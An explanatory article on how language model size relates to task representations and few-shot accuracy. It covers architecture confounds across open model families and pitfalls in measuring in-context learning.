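# How model size affects internal task representations and few-shot accuracy in language models

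## Few-shot prompts, task representations and model size

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then fix its internal numbers, called parameters or weights. A user can still get the model to do a task it was never specifically trained for by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives. Researchers use the term in-context learning for doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Larger models, which have more parameters, are usually better at this, but it is harder to establish why, because several different changes inside the model can raise its score.

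### One prompt, from tokens to answer

Take the following prompt, a shortened form of an example in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* by Han, Song and colleagues (2025):

apple → red, banana → yellow, lemon →

The two complete pairs are demonstrations, "lemon" is the query, and the correct continuation is "yellow". The prompt doesn't state that the task is to name the colour of a fruit, so the model has to infer this from the pairs. With "lemon →" alone, "citrus" or "limón" would be as reasonable as "yellow". Few-shot accuracy is the share of new queries that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains a few demonstrations. Zero-shot accuracy is the share it answers correctly when the prompt contains none.

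Before the model can process the prompt, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Suppose that each word and each arrow here is one token. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that it holds for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds something to the hidden state it receives. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the update for token i at layer l in a form equivalent to this one:

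h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Σₖ a(i, l, k) + m(i, l)

Here h is the hidden state, a(i, l, k) is the output of the k-th attention head in the layer, and m(i, l) is the output of a feed-forward block, which works on one token position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones. The weights sum to one and depend on how well the hidden states match under matrices learned in training. The head then takes the weighted sum of those hidden states, transforms it with further learned matrices and adds the result to the hidden state at the current position.

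After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final arrow by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). If "yellow" has the highest probability, the model answers "yellow".

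This architecture limits where information about the task can be. Heads read only from the current and earlier positions, so the hidden state of "apple" cannot contain information about "red", and the pairing can first appear at the position of "red". *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest route by which the pairing could affect the answer. Information moves from each demonstration's input to its output, and from there to the last separator (the final arrow), which also receives information from the query. A fuller version adds links between demonstrations, so that the state at "yellow" can also reflect "apple → red". A head reads only what the preceding layers have produced, so the step from "apple" to "red" has to happen at a lower layer than the step from "red" to the final arrow. A task representation, meaning whatever in the hidden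 states distinguishes one task from another, therefore needs some depth to form, and only the layers above it can use it.

### The two-stage formula

Han and colleagues describe in-context learning as two stages, with a formula from Bayesian statistics:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | D) dz

D is the set of demonstrations, here the pairs (apple, red) and (banana, yellow), x is the query ("lemon"), and y is a possible answer. The variable z is a task that might link inputs to outputs. It is latent, meaning that it doesn't appear in the prompt and the model has to infer it. p(z | D) is the probability of task z given the demonstrations, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of answer y to query x if z is the task. The integral adds up the product of these two probabilities over all possible tasks. Task encoding is the process of inferring p(z | D) and representing the result. Task execution,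 which Han and colleagues call task decoding, is the process of applying the inferred task to the query.

If there are only two candidate tasks, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose one task is "name the colour of the fruit" and the other is "answer red for a five-letter word and yellow for a six-letter word", which fits both demonstrations equally well but gives "red" for lemon. If a model puts probability 0.9 on the colour task, and would answer "yellow" with probability 0.9 when doing that task, the probability of "yellow" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the encoding is weaker, so that the colour task gets only 0.5, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. It also falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the encoding is unchanged but the model would answer "yellow" with probability only 0.5 when doing the colour task. These numbers are invented, but they show why accuracy alone cannot reveal whether encoding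 or execution failed.

More demonstrations help with the first stage. Han and colleagues' full example also contains (grape, purple), which rules out the letter-counting task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general argument. Each candidate task z has a weight proportional to p(z) · exp(n · r(z)), where p(z) is its probability before any demonstrations, n is the number of demonstrations, and r(z) is the average log-ratio, per demonstration, between the probability of the prompt under z and its probability under the true task. For the true task, r is zero and the exponential is one. For a wrong task, r tends to a negative number if the demonstrations carry enough evidence, and the weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. With r = −1, the exponential is about 0.018 after four demonstrations.

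The proof rests on strong assumptions. Xie and colleagues suppose that every training document comes from one hidden concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model (a simple random generator of sequences), and that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the same family. The evidence in each demonstration must also outweigh the error caused by the difference between a list of unrelated pairs and ordinary text. Finally, they assume that the language model fits its training distribution exactly. This last assumption matters most here because adding parameters cannot improve a model that already fits perfectly. Size can therefore matter only through how closely a real model approximates one factor or the other.

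Connecting the formula to measurements takes two further steps. First, the demonstrations in the version above affect the answer only through z, whereas attention in real models can reach the demonstrations and the query at every layer. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) raises this difficulty and looks for a single hidden state that can stand in for the demonstrations. Second, Han and colleagues define task encoding as learning separable representations, so that prompts for different tasks produce hidden states in different regions. That is a reasonable hypothesis about how a network would store p(z | D), but it does not follow from the formula, and a model could in principle keep the information in a form that simple distance measures miss.

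### Three explanations of a higher score

Larger models may encode the task more distinctly. In a small model, the hidden state at the final arrow might be nearly the same whether the demonstrations pair fruits with colours or with tastes, so later layers would receive an ambiguous signal. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect something like this. It proves that, in a simplified model trained on a mixture of regression tasks, a network of width N does best to keep the N features with the greatest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that feature strengths within each fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25. The rare task's best feature then ranks fifth, behind four features of the common task, so a network would need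 a width of at least five to represent any of the rare task.

The theorem supports this explanation only indirectly, because each task in its setting has its own output module and the network never has to infer the task from demonstrations. A missing feature could just as well be one the model needs to carry out the task as one it needs to identify it.

The second possibility is that larger models encode the task about as well as smaller ones but execute it better. A small model might represent "name the colour" clearly and still fail to retrieve the colour of a lemon. The same could happen with tasks that rest on facts, such as naming a country's capital, or on calculation. Han and colleagues make the general point that either stage can be the bottleneck, since a model will fail if it cannot tell which task the demonstrations call for or if it has not learned the procedure for that task.

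*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates task recognition from task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and labels without using how they are paired. A model could do this even if the prompt wrongly paired apple with yellow and banana with red. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs, as when the prompt replaces the colours with arbitrary digits. This differs from the distinction between encoding a task and executing it, because recognition and learning each require both steps. A gain in task learning is therefore not by itself evidence of better execution.

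The remaining explanation is that models of different sizes rely on different internal components. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two candidates. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. At the final arrow of the fruit prompt, such a head would attend to "red" and "yellow", which came after the earlier arrows, and could raise the probability of both. The outputs of function-vector heads contribute causally to a function vector, a compact representation of the task. The difference matters because a model can get the right answer by copying. "Yellow" already appears in the fruit prompt, so a model that picked at random between the two earlier answers would be right half the time without using any information about lemons. A query such as "grape", whose expected answer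 is not in the prompt, would reveal the copying.

Yang and colleagues divide the heads differently, looking for some that push the hidden state towards the set of possible labels (such as all the colour words) and others that turn it towards the correct label within that set. On either division, a larger model could reach its answers through a different balance of heads than a smaller one. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since new components might improve encoding, execution or both.

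Each explanation leads to different expectations, which the following table sets side by side.

| Larger models score higher because they... | Distinctness of tasks in the hidden states | Accuracy gap when the task is unmistakable to both models | Effect of disabling one type of head |
|---|---|---|---|
| encode the task more distinctly | Rises with size, in step with accuracy | Narrows or closes | No specific prediction |
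| execute the task better | About equal across sizes | Remains | No specific prediction |
| rely on different components | Could go either way | Could go either way | Large loss of accuracy at one size, small loss at another |

The clearer signal in the third column has to come from an explicit instruction, additional demonstrations, or hidden states that the same model produced on other prompts. Researchers cannot simply copy a hidden state from a large model into a small one, because the two usually have vectors of different lengths and in any case use them differently. Wrong answers can also help show why a model failed. "Citrus" suggests that the model did not identify the task, while "green" suggests that it did but could not carry it out. Some wrong answers are ambiguous, such as "red", which is a failed attempt at the colour task but a correct answer to the letter-counting one.

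### What a size comparison is

In a size comparison, a researcher gives the same prompts to models of different sizes, scores them in the same way and examines how the results change with parameter count. The models usually come from one family, a set of sizes released together under one name. The comparison is observational unless the researcher trains the models, and the models may also differ in the amount and selection of training text, how the tokenizer splits words, and any later fine-tuning.

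Models in the same family can also differ in architecture. In Pythia, a widely used open family, the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and 384 attention heads, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and 128 heads, each four times as wide, according to Yin and Steinhardt. If the two models represent a task differently, the cause could be depth or head width rather than the total number of parameters.

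The amount of training raises a subtler problem. Huang and colleagues start from a standard formula for a model's loss, its average prediction error on text:

L(N, T) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of parameters, T is the amount of training data (they write D, which here stands for demonstrations), and L₀ is the error that no model can remove. A, B, α and β are positive constants. From this they distinguish two situations. In the first, the smaller model is undertrained: it has the higher loss when developers train both models with the best use of their computing budgets, but with unlimited data its loss would fall below that of the larger model as trained. In the second, its loss would stay above the larger model's by more than a small margin even with unlimited data, and only more parameters can bring it closer. They call their argument phenomenological because the power law may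 not hold in the limit.

The same formula gives a reason to compare models trained on identical data. The term B/T^β is then equal for both models, so their difference in loss depends only on the terms containing N. That difference is an effect of size at that amount of training, though the smaller model might have reached the same loss with more data. This reasoning applies to average loss over all text, and few-shot accuracy on a particular task and the distinctness of the hidden states may not follow the formula.

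## Choosing models that differ mainly in size

Adding parameters to a transformer changes its shape, because the new parameters have to go into more layers, longer hidden states or larger feed-forward blocks. Developers usually change the training too, for example by giving the larger model more text, lowering its learning rate (how far the weights move at each training step) or training the smaller model to imitate a larger one. Researchers who want to attribute a difference in few-shot accuracy to size therefore have to check what else changed and choose models with few other differences.

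### Where the extra parameters go

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models in eight sizes, built for research on how models change with size and training. Biderman and colleagues kept the design consistent even where they expected this to reduce the smaller models' performance somewhat. The models still vary a good deal in shape. The table below combines their figures with the head counts and head dimensions in Yin and Steinhardt, whose list stops at 6.9B. The last row follows from Biderman and colleagues' figures.

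| Model | Layers | Width (length of a hidden state) | Heads in total | Head dimension | Parameters outside the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 48 | 64 | 19 million |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 144 | 64 | 85 million |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 384 | 64 | 302 million |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 128 | 256 | 806 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 384 | 128 | 1.21 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 1,024 | 80 | 2.52 billion |
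| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 128 | 6.44 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 1,440 | 128 | 11.3 billion |

A rough count explains how the 1B model can have more parameters than the 410M model with fewer layers. In a standard transformer of this type, the attention heads of one layer hold about 4d² parameters and the feed-forward block about 8d², where d is the width, so a model with L layers has

N ≈ 12 · L · d²

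parameters outside its embeddings. For the 410M model this gives 12 × 24 × 1,024², or 302 million, and for the 1B model 12 × 16 × 2,048², or 805 million. Both are within about 0.1% of the published figures. Doubling the width makes each layer four times as expensive, so the 1B model can lose a third of the layers and still end up with 2.7 times as many parameters.

The formula does not include the number of heads. In Pythia, the width equals the number of heads per layer times the head dimension, so splitting a width of 2,048 into 8 heads of 256, as in the 1B model, gives the same parameter count as splitting it into 16 heads of 128, as in the 1.4B model. Head dimension therefore does not rise or fall steadily with model size in this family. This may affect how well function vectors work, and it matters for any method that works on single heads. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, treat the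 top 2% of heads by score as the representative set, which is about eight heads in the 410M model and three in the 1B model.

Two pairs of models in the table are much better for comparing sizes than the rest, because only the width, and with it the head dimension, changes within each pair. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 384 heads, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and 1,024 heads.

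GPT-2, an older OpenAI family that Yin and Steinhardt also study, has the opposite layout. Its head dimension is 64 at all four sizes, while the number of layers rises from 12 to 48 and the total number of heads from 144 to 1,200. A trend that appears in both families is therefore hard to attribute to head dimension, though depth could still explain much of it.

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) compared wide and deep versions of a 9B model to test how much shape matters when the number of parameters stays the same. The deep version averaged 52.0 on four benchmarks and the wide version 50.8. The difference in accuracy is small, but two models with similar scores can still form their task representations at different depths.

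The published dimensions of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google DeepMind, also show that the parts of a layer can grow by very different amounts. From the 9B to the 27B model, attention-head parameters increase from about 1.9 to 2.6 billion, while feed-forward parameters increase from about 6.5 to 23.4 billion. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the extra feed-forward capacity could at most sharpen a representation after the information has arrived, or help the model carry out the task.

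Finally, a model's size depends on which parameters are counted. The embedding matrices, which turn tokens into vectors and the final vector into scores for the next token, make up over 70% of the smallest Pythia model and well under a tenth of the largest. The largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest, or about 600 times as many if embeddings are excluded. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding embeddings for most analyses. Anyone who fits a trend line against size should report which count they used.

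### Training that changes with size

Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, with the same batch size (the amount of text per training step). Larger models got lower learning rates, however, from 0.001 at 70M parameters to 0.00012 at 12B.

Training every model on the same amount of data also gives the smaller ones more tokens per parameter. The 70M model saw about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model about 25. A family of models of different sizes cannot keep both the amount of data and this ratio equal. Pythia's designers kept the data equal, which makes the loss formula in the previous section easier to apply.

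The same text can also affect models of different sizes differently. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on few-shot questions whose terms are common in the training data. After 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, this correlation appeared in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more but was largely absent from the smaller ones. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the Llama Team at Meta (2024) added the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the last stretch of training. The 8B model improved by 24.0% and 6.4% on the respective validation questions, while the 405B model hardly improved. The team suggests that the large model's in-context learning is good enough to do without such material. It may also have had less room to improve. Under either explanation, the gap between two sizes depends on which data they share, and the loss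 formula doesn't capture this because it has separate terms for size and data.

Outside Pythia, the amount of text often grows with the model. The Gemma Team trained Gemma 2 on 2 trillion tokens at 2B, 8 trillion at 9B and 13 trillion at 27B. They also used two training methods. The 27B model learned from scratch by predicting the next token, whereas the 2B and 9B models learned by distillation, in which a small model (the student) imitates the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). At each position the student minimises

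−Σₓ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

where c is the preceding text, x runs over the possible next tokens, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Take the text "the lemon is", followed in the training data by "yellow". Ordinary training rewards only "yellow". A teacher that gives "yellow" 0.6 and "sour" 0.3 passes on that "sour" was also a sensible continuation, which is something the larger model had worked out.

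The effect of distillation is large enough to be mistaken for an effect of size. In *Gemma 2*, a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks from scratch and 67.7 with distillation from a 7B teacher. A 400M model with distillation reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 17, the same as a 1B model, 2.5 times its size, without distillation.

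In Gemma 2, distillation favours the 2B and 9B models, while the additional training tokens favour the 27B model. These effects may partly cancel, but we can't determine by how much from the released models, and we can't reliably infer effects on hidden states from the benchmark gains. If the 9B model separated tasks as well as the 27B model, separation might have stopped improving with size, or distillation might have helped the 9B model.

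Researchers also cannot subtract a fixed amount for distillation, because the gain depends on the teacher and the length of training. In the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), a smaller teacher produced a better student in short training runs, but a larger teacher did so in long ones. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that larger teachers do not always help, and that in one setting with 300 billion training tokens, a 3.8B teacher produced a better student than an 8B teacher.

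After the main training, or pretraining, developers usually tune a model to follow instructions, and this tuning can also differ between sizes. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the 32B model of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, but a shorter course of distillation from larger models for those of 14B and below. The Llama Team likewise used their 405B model to improve the 8B and 70B models at this stage. The tuned versions therefore differ in training as well as size. The developers also release the versions from before this tuning, known as base models, which are better for comparing sizes.

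### Five families side by side

The next table lists the model families that appear most often in research on task representations. The figures come from the developers' reports, except those for Llama 3.1's layers, which come from a survey named below.

| Family | Sizes | Layers | Training tokens | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 6 to 36, not always rising | About 300 billion at every size | From scratch, same text in the same order |
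| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 26, 42, 46 | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | 2B and 9B by distillation, 27B from scratch |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Five local layers for each global one | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | All by distillation |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 28, 28, 36, 36, 40, 64 | About 36 trillion at every size | Shared pretraining stages; distillation in the later tuning up to 14B |
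| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 32, 80, 126 | About 15 trillion | From scratch; the 405B model helps to tune the others |

Qwen3's base models allow a fairly controlled comparison of size, despite the family's reputation for heavy tuning. All of them went through the same three stages of pretraining, and two pairs match in depth and number of attention heads. The 0.6B and 1.7B models have 28 layers with 16 heads per layer, and the 4B and 8B models have 36 layers with 32 heads per layer. However, the 4B model uses one matrix for both input and output embeddings, while the 8B model uses two. The Qwen Team also set the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. Their architecture table omits the width, which anyone measuring distances between hidden states will need. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) gives it as 1,024 at 0.6B, 2,560 at 4B and 5,120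 at 14B.

Llama 3.1 covers the widest range at large sizes. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists its main settings, including 32, 64 and 128 heads per layer and widths that give every model a head dimension of 128. However, from 8B to 405B, depth grows almost fourfold and the peak learning rate falls by nearly the same factor.

Gemma 3 is the hardest of the five to use for claims about size. Its 1B model has no image encoder, so it cannot have learned from the images that the other three processed, and it accepts 32,000 tokens of context where they accept 128,000. The number of training tokens also increases sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest. Each model has local layers, whose heads reach back only 1,024 tokens, and global layers, whose heads can attend to the whole prompt. A prompt with a few short demonstrations fits inside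 the local window, so the difference in reach hardly matters, but the two kinds of layer still encode word order with different settings.

Gemma 3's mix of local and global attention layers affected how Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) searched for the layer with the best task vector in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They tried every third layer in the 4B and 12B models, which included both types, but every sixth layer in the 27B model, which included only global layers. The wider spacing saves a lot of computation, but it also gives the largest model fewer candidates, so a lower score for its best layer could result from the search rather than the model's size. Such differences matter much less for their question of whether one pattern recurs across models than they would for a claim about size. They found the pattern again in Qwen3 at 4B, 8B and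 14B.

Han and colleagues use Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to show that their result, a correlation across tasks within each model, holds in models of different sizes. The 2B and 27B Gemma 2 models were trained on different numbers of tokens, which could easily create a difference between their average scores but cannot create a correlation within either model.

When the largest model does not fit on their hardware, researchers sometimes introduce a confound by quantizing it, or rounding its parameters to fewer bits. Quantization saves memory but slightly alters the computation. Gemma 3 27B, for example, takes up 54 gigabytes with 16 bits per parameter and about 14 with 4 bits. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed scaling in the original LLaMA family, running the 7B and 13B models at their native precision but the 33B and 65B models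 with 8-bit integers, so precision changed along with size. Running the smaller models at both precisions would show whether the change affected the results.

### Total and active parameters

The models discussed so far are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. Its size can therefore be given as total parameters, which are all those it stores, or as active parameters, which are those it uses for a given token.

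Qwen3-235B-A22B, which the Qwen Team released with open weights in 2025, has 235 billion total parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. Each token uses 8 of the model's 128 experts, or about 6%, but the active share of all parameters is 9% because every token also passes through the attention heads. The model has about seven times as many total parameters as the dense Qwen3-32B, but a third fewer active ones. A chart of few-shot accuracy against size could therefore make it look weak for its size if the axis shows total parameters, or strong if it shows active parameters.

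Neither the total nor the active parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model matches the size of the dense model it performs like. According to the Qwen Team, their mixture-of-experts base models perform about as well as dense ones trained on the same data while using a fifth of the active parameters. By that rule, the smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, would match a dense model of about 15 billion parameters, far more than its 3 billion active parameters and far fewer than its 30 billion total. Prompts for two different tasks may also pass through different experts, which could push their hidden states apart in a way that has no counterpart in a dense model. The simplest choice for a first study of size is to leave these models out. A study that includes them should report both counts.

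### What closed models rule out

Developers of most of the strongest commercial models release neither the weights nor the parameter counts. In a comparison with competing reasoning models, the Qwen Team listed 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, but left the architecture and both counts blank for OpenAI's o1, xAI's Grok 3 beta and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

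Outsiders can still send closed models few-shot prompts and score the answers. They can also test whether the accuracy gap between two models closes when the prompt names the task. But they don't know the models' sizes and can't access their hidden states, so they can't measure how far apart the task representations are, insert a task vector or switch off an attention head. Any trend found in open models therefore remains untested on closed ones unless the companies run the tests themselves.

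### One controlled family or several larger ones

That leaves a choice between Pythia, which is well controlled but small, and several families that reach larger sizes under looser conditions.

Pythia's 2.8B and 6.9B models have the same training text, text order, batch size, number of layers and number of heads, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The difference could still come from width, head dimension, learning rate or chance, since each size was trained only once on a given dataset. Biderman and colleagues trained a second copy of the family on the same text with near-duplicates removed, so a researcher can at least check whether the difference appears in both copies. They also list models from other families with the same architecture and the same number of parameters outside the embeddings, such as Meta's OPT-6.7B for Pythia 6.9B. If OPT-6.7B and Pythia 6.9B differ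 in task separation as much as Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B do, then training details can produce a gap that large without a change in size.

Experiments with Pythia cannot show whether the difference persists above 12 billion parameters, or in models trained on far more text, such as Qwen3, which was trained on about 120 times as many tokens. Small models with little training may also fail a hard task at every size, which leaves no accuracy to explain.

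Families with larger models can extend the range of sizes, and agreement between families is stronger evidence when their confounds differ. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 both train their larger models on more text, so finding a rise with size in both is only slightly stronger evidence than finding it in one. Qwen3's base models and Llama 3.1 keep the amount of text roughly constant, so a rise in those families would need another explanation, such as depth. Qwen3's 4B and 8B models can help test that explanation because they have the same number of layers. Yin and Steinhardt combined families on a modest scale, using seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

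Disagreement between model families is harder to interpret. Suppose that task separation rises steadily with size in Pythia but is flat from 9B to 27B in Gemma 2. Separation may have stopped rising with size, or distillation may have raised it in the 9B model. More measurements on the same three Gemma models would not show which explanation is right. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B would make a better test because they cover that size range and were pretrained without distillation.

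## Measuring few-shot accuracy at each size

A few-shot score depends on the model, but also on which demonstrations the prompt contains, how it presents them, what counts as a correct answer and how often a random guess would be right. Any of these can affect small and large models differently, which can create an apparent effect of size or hide a real one.

### Demonstrations, chance and scoring

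For short tasks such as naming the colour of a fruit, Yin and Steinhardt use prompts with ten demonstrations and one query. The query's correct answer does not appear elsewhere in the prompt, so a model cannot answer correctly by copying. They run 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks and calculate the share of correct answers.

Other researchers use more or fewer demonstrations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used as many as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. A comparison of model sizes needs the same number of demonstrations for every model, and preferably results at several numbers. Picking the best number separately for each model inflates few-shot accuracy. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), a study of how well language models predict people's choice of transport, tried one to ten examples and compared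 the best result with the zero-shot score. If all ten settings were equally good and each measurement had an independent random error of about 2 percentage points, the best of the ten would be about 3 points too high on average.

The choice, order and wording of the demonstrations also affect few-shot accuracy. Pan and colleagues draw new demonstrations for every test query and average over three prompt templates, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky prompt. Giving every model the same prompts prevents differences in score that come from one model receiving easier demonstrations, but a format can still suit one model better than another. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that longer worked solutions in the demonstrations generally raised scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, though individual models responded differently. For standard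 benchmarks, the model's developers chose demonstrations that gave strong results across several models, which is fairer than tuning them on one.

Accuracy also has to be read against the chance level. Guessing gives 50% on a task with two equally common labels and about 17% on a task with six. Researchers can put such tasks on one scale by computing

(a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is accuracy and c is the chance level. An accuracy of 60% then becomes 0.20 with two labels and 0.52 with six. If 70% of the test queries have the same label, c should be 0.7, because a model can reach that score by always giving this label. For tasks with open answers, Yin and Steinhardt estimate chance by drawing outputs at random from the task's own data and checking how often they are right. A small model that has worked out only that the answers are colours would do about as well as this baseline.

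The strictest common scoring rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. If the only reference is "yellow", then "pale yellow" fails. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes exact match as useful for short, unambiguous answers and notes that a list of accepted synonyms makes it less rigid. Pan and colleagues avoid the problem by using single-token labels and reading the model's prediction for that token directly.

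When a model writes out its reasoning, software has to extract the final answer from the text, and errors in this step can distort the comparison between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common evaluation software for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, takes the last number in the output as the answer. Without demonstrations, models often put the answer in a marked box, as instructed, and then kept writing. An output with 18 in the box and a closing remark about "7 days" would count as 7. Under this rule, few-shot prompts beat zero-shot prompts. When Cheng and colleagues read the number in the box instead, zero-shot accuracy rose above all the few-shot scores they had obtained with the old rule. The demonstrations had mainly taught the models where to put the answer. If small models break the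 expected format more often than large ones, the same fault will look like an effect of size, so evaluators should read a sample of wrong answers from every model.

### Absolute accuracy and the gain over zero-shot

Few-shot accuracy includes whatever the model could already do without demonstrations. Subtracting zero-shot accuracy leaves the gain, which is closer to what a study of task representations needs to explain. The gain can be a small part of the total. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. (These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words.)

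The few-shot gain measures different things depending on the zero-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues' zero-shot prompts included a plain-language instruction that identified the task. A prompt with only "lemon →" doesn't identify the task, so the gain over it includes the benefit of demonstrations showing what the task is. Two studies can therefore report very different gains for the same model without their results conflicting.

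Absolute accuracy and gain can also lead to opposite conclusions. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared zero-shot prompts containing an instruction with prompts that added four demonstrations. The table gives accuracies in per cent for direct answers, without written reasoning.

| Dataset | GPT-5, zero-shot | GPT-5, 4-shot | Gain | Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | Qwen3-8B, 4-shot | Gain |
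|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 87.8 | 88.6 | +0.8 | 78.5 | 86.0 | +7.5 |
| TREC-QC (question types) | 93.0 | 93.6 | +0.6 | 80.2 | 77.2 | −3.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.5 | 96.0 | +1.5 | 92.1 | 93.8 | +1.7 |
| SemEval-2018 (irony) | 85.4 | 86.7 | +1.4 | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.6 |
| iSarcasmEval (sarcasm) | 82.8 | 83.9 | +1.1 | 32.1 | 43.9 | +11.9 |

GPT-5 is more accurate on every dataset, but Qwen3-8B gains about six points on average from demonstrations and GPT-5 only one, partly because GPT-5 has little room to improve. Qwen3-8B's largest gains also start from very low scores. Its zero-shot score on irony is at chance, and its score on sarcasm, another task with two labels, stays below 50% even with demonstrations. In these cases the demonstrations may have corrected a bias towards one label rather than taught the model to recognise irony. Studies should therefore report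 the zero-shot score, few-shot score and chance level for each model, not just the gain. This is also not a controlled comparison of size, since the two models come from different developers and OpenAI has not published GPT-5's parameter count. Guo and colleagues also call the larger model GPT-5.2 in places.

### How exact match bends a size curve

Suppose a bitwise arithmetic task has a five-digit binary answer, such as 10110. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors in different digits are independent, the probability of an exact match is p⁵. Digit accuracies of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 then give exact-match accuracies of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.59. If three models of increasing size had these digit accuracies, accuracy would rise by equal steps of 0.1 on single digits, but by 0.16 and then 0.26 on whole answers. The steps become more uneven as answers get longer. With ten digits,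 the three models would score 0.03, 0.11 and 0.35, and the smallest would seem unable to do the task.

The exact-match score of 0.17 depends on the independence assumption. Suppose a model instead solves 40% of the problems completely and guesses every digit of the rest. Its digit accuracy is still 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, but its exact-match score is about 0.42. Researchers can't calculate one score from the other, so they have to measure both.

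Accuracy can jump even when the answer is one token, because it depends only on whether the correct token has the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.48 to 0.52 on a two-label task, the answer changes from wrong to right, although the model has hardly changed.

This is the background to a long dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in smaller models and appear suddenly above some size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates their argument that accuracy and exact match jump sharply where the underlying token probabilities follow a smooth curve. In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples, the GPT-3 family's accuracy on longer answers rose abruptly with size, but the abrupt rise disappeared when they changed the metric. The five-digit calculation shows that this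 can happen, but not how often it explains an observed jump.

Some of the evidence against a purely metric-based explanation predates that explanation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) rescored three text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained under all of them. The paper left out two other tasks, one of which is unscrambling a word, because partial credit makes no sense for them.

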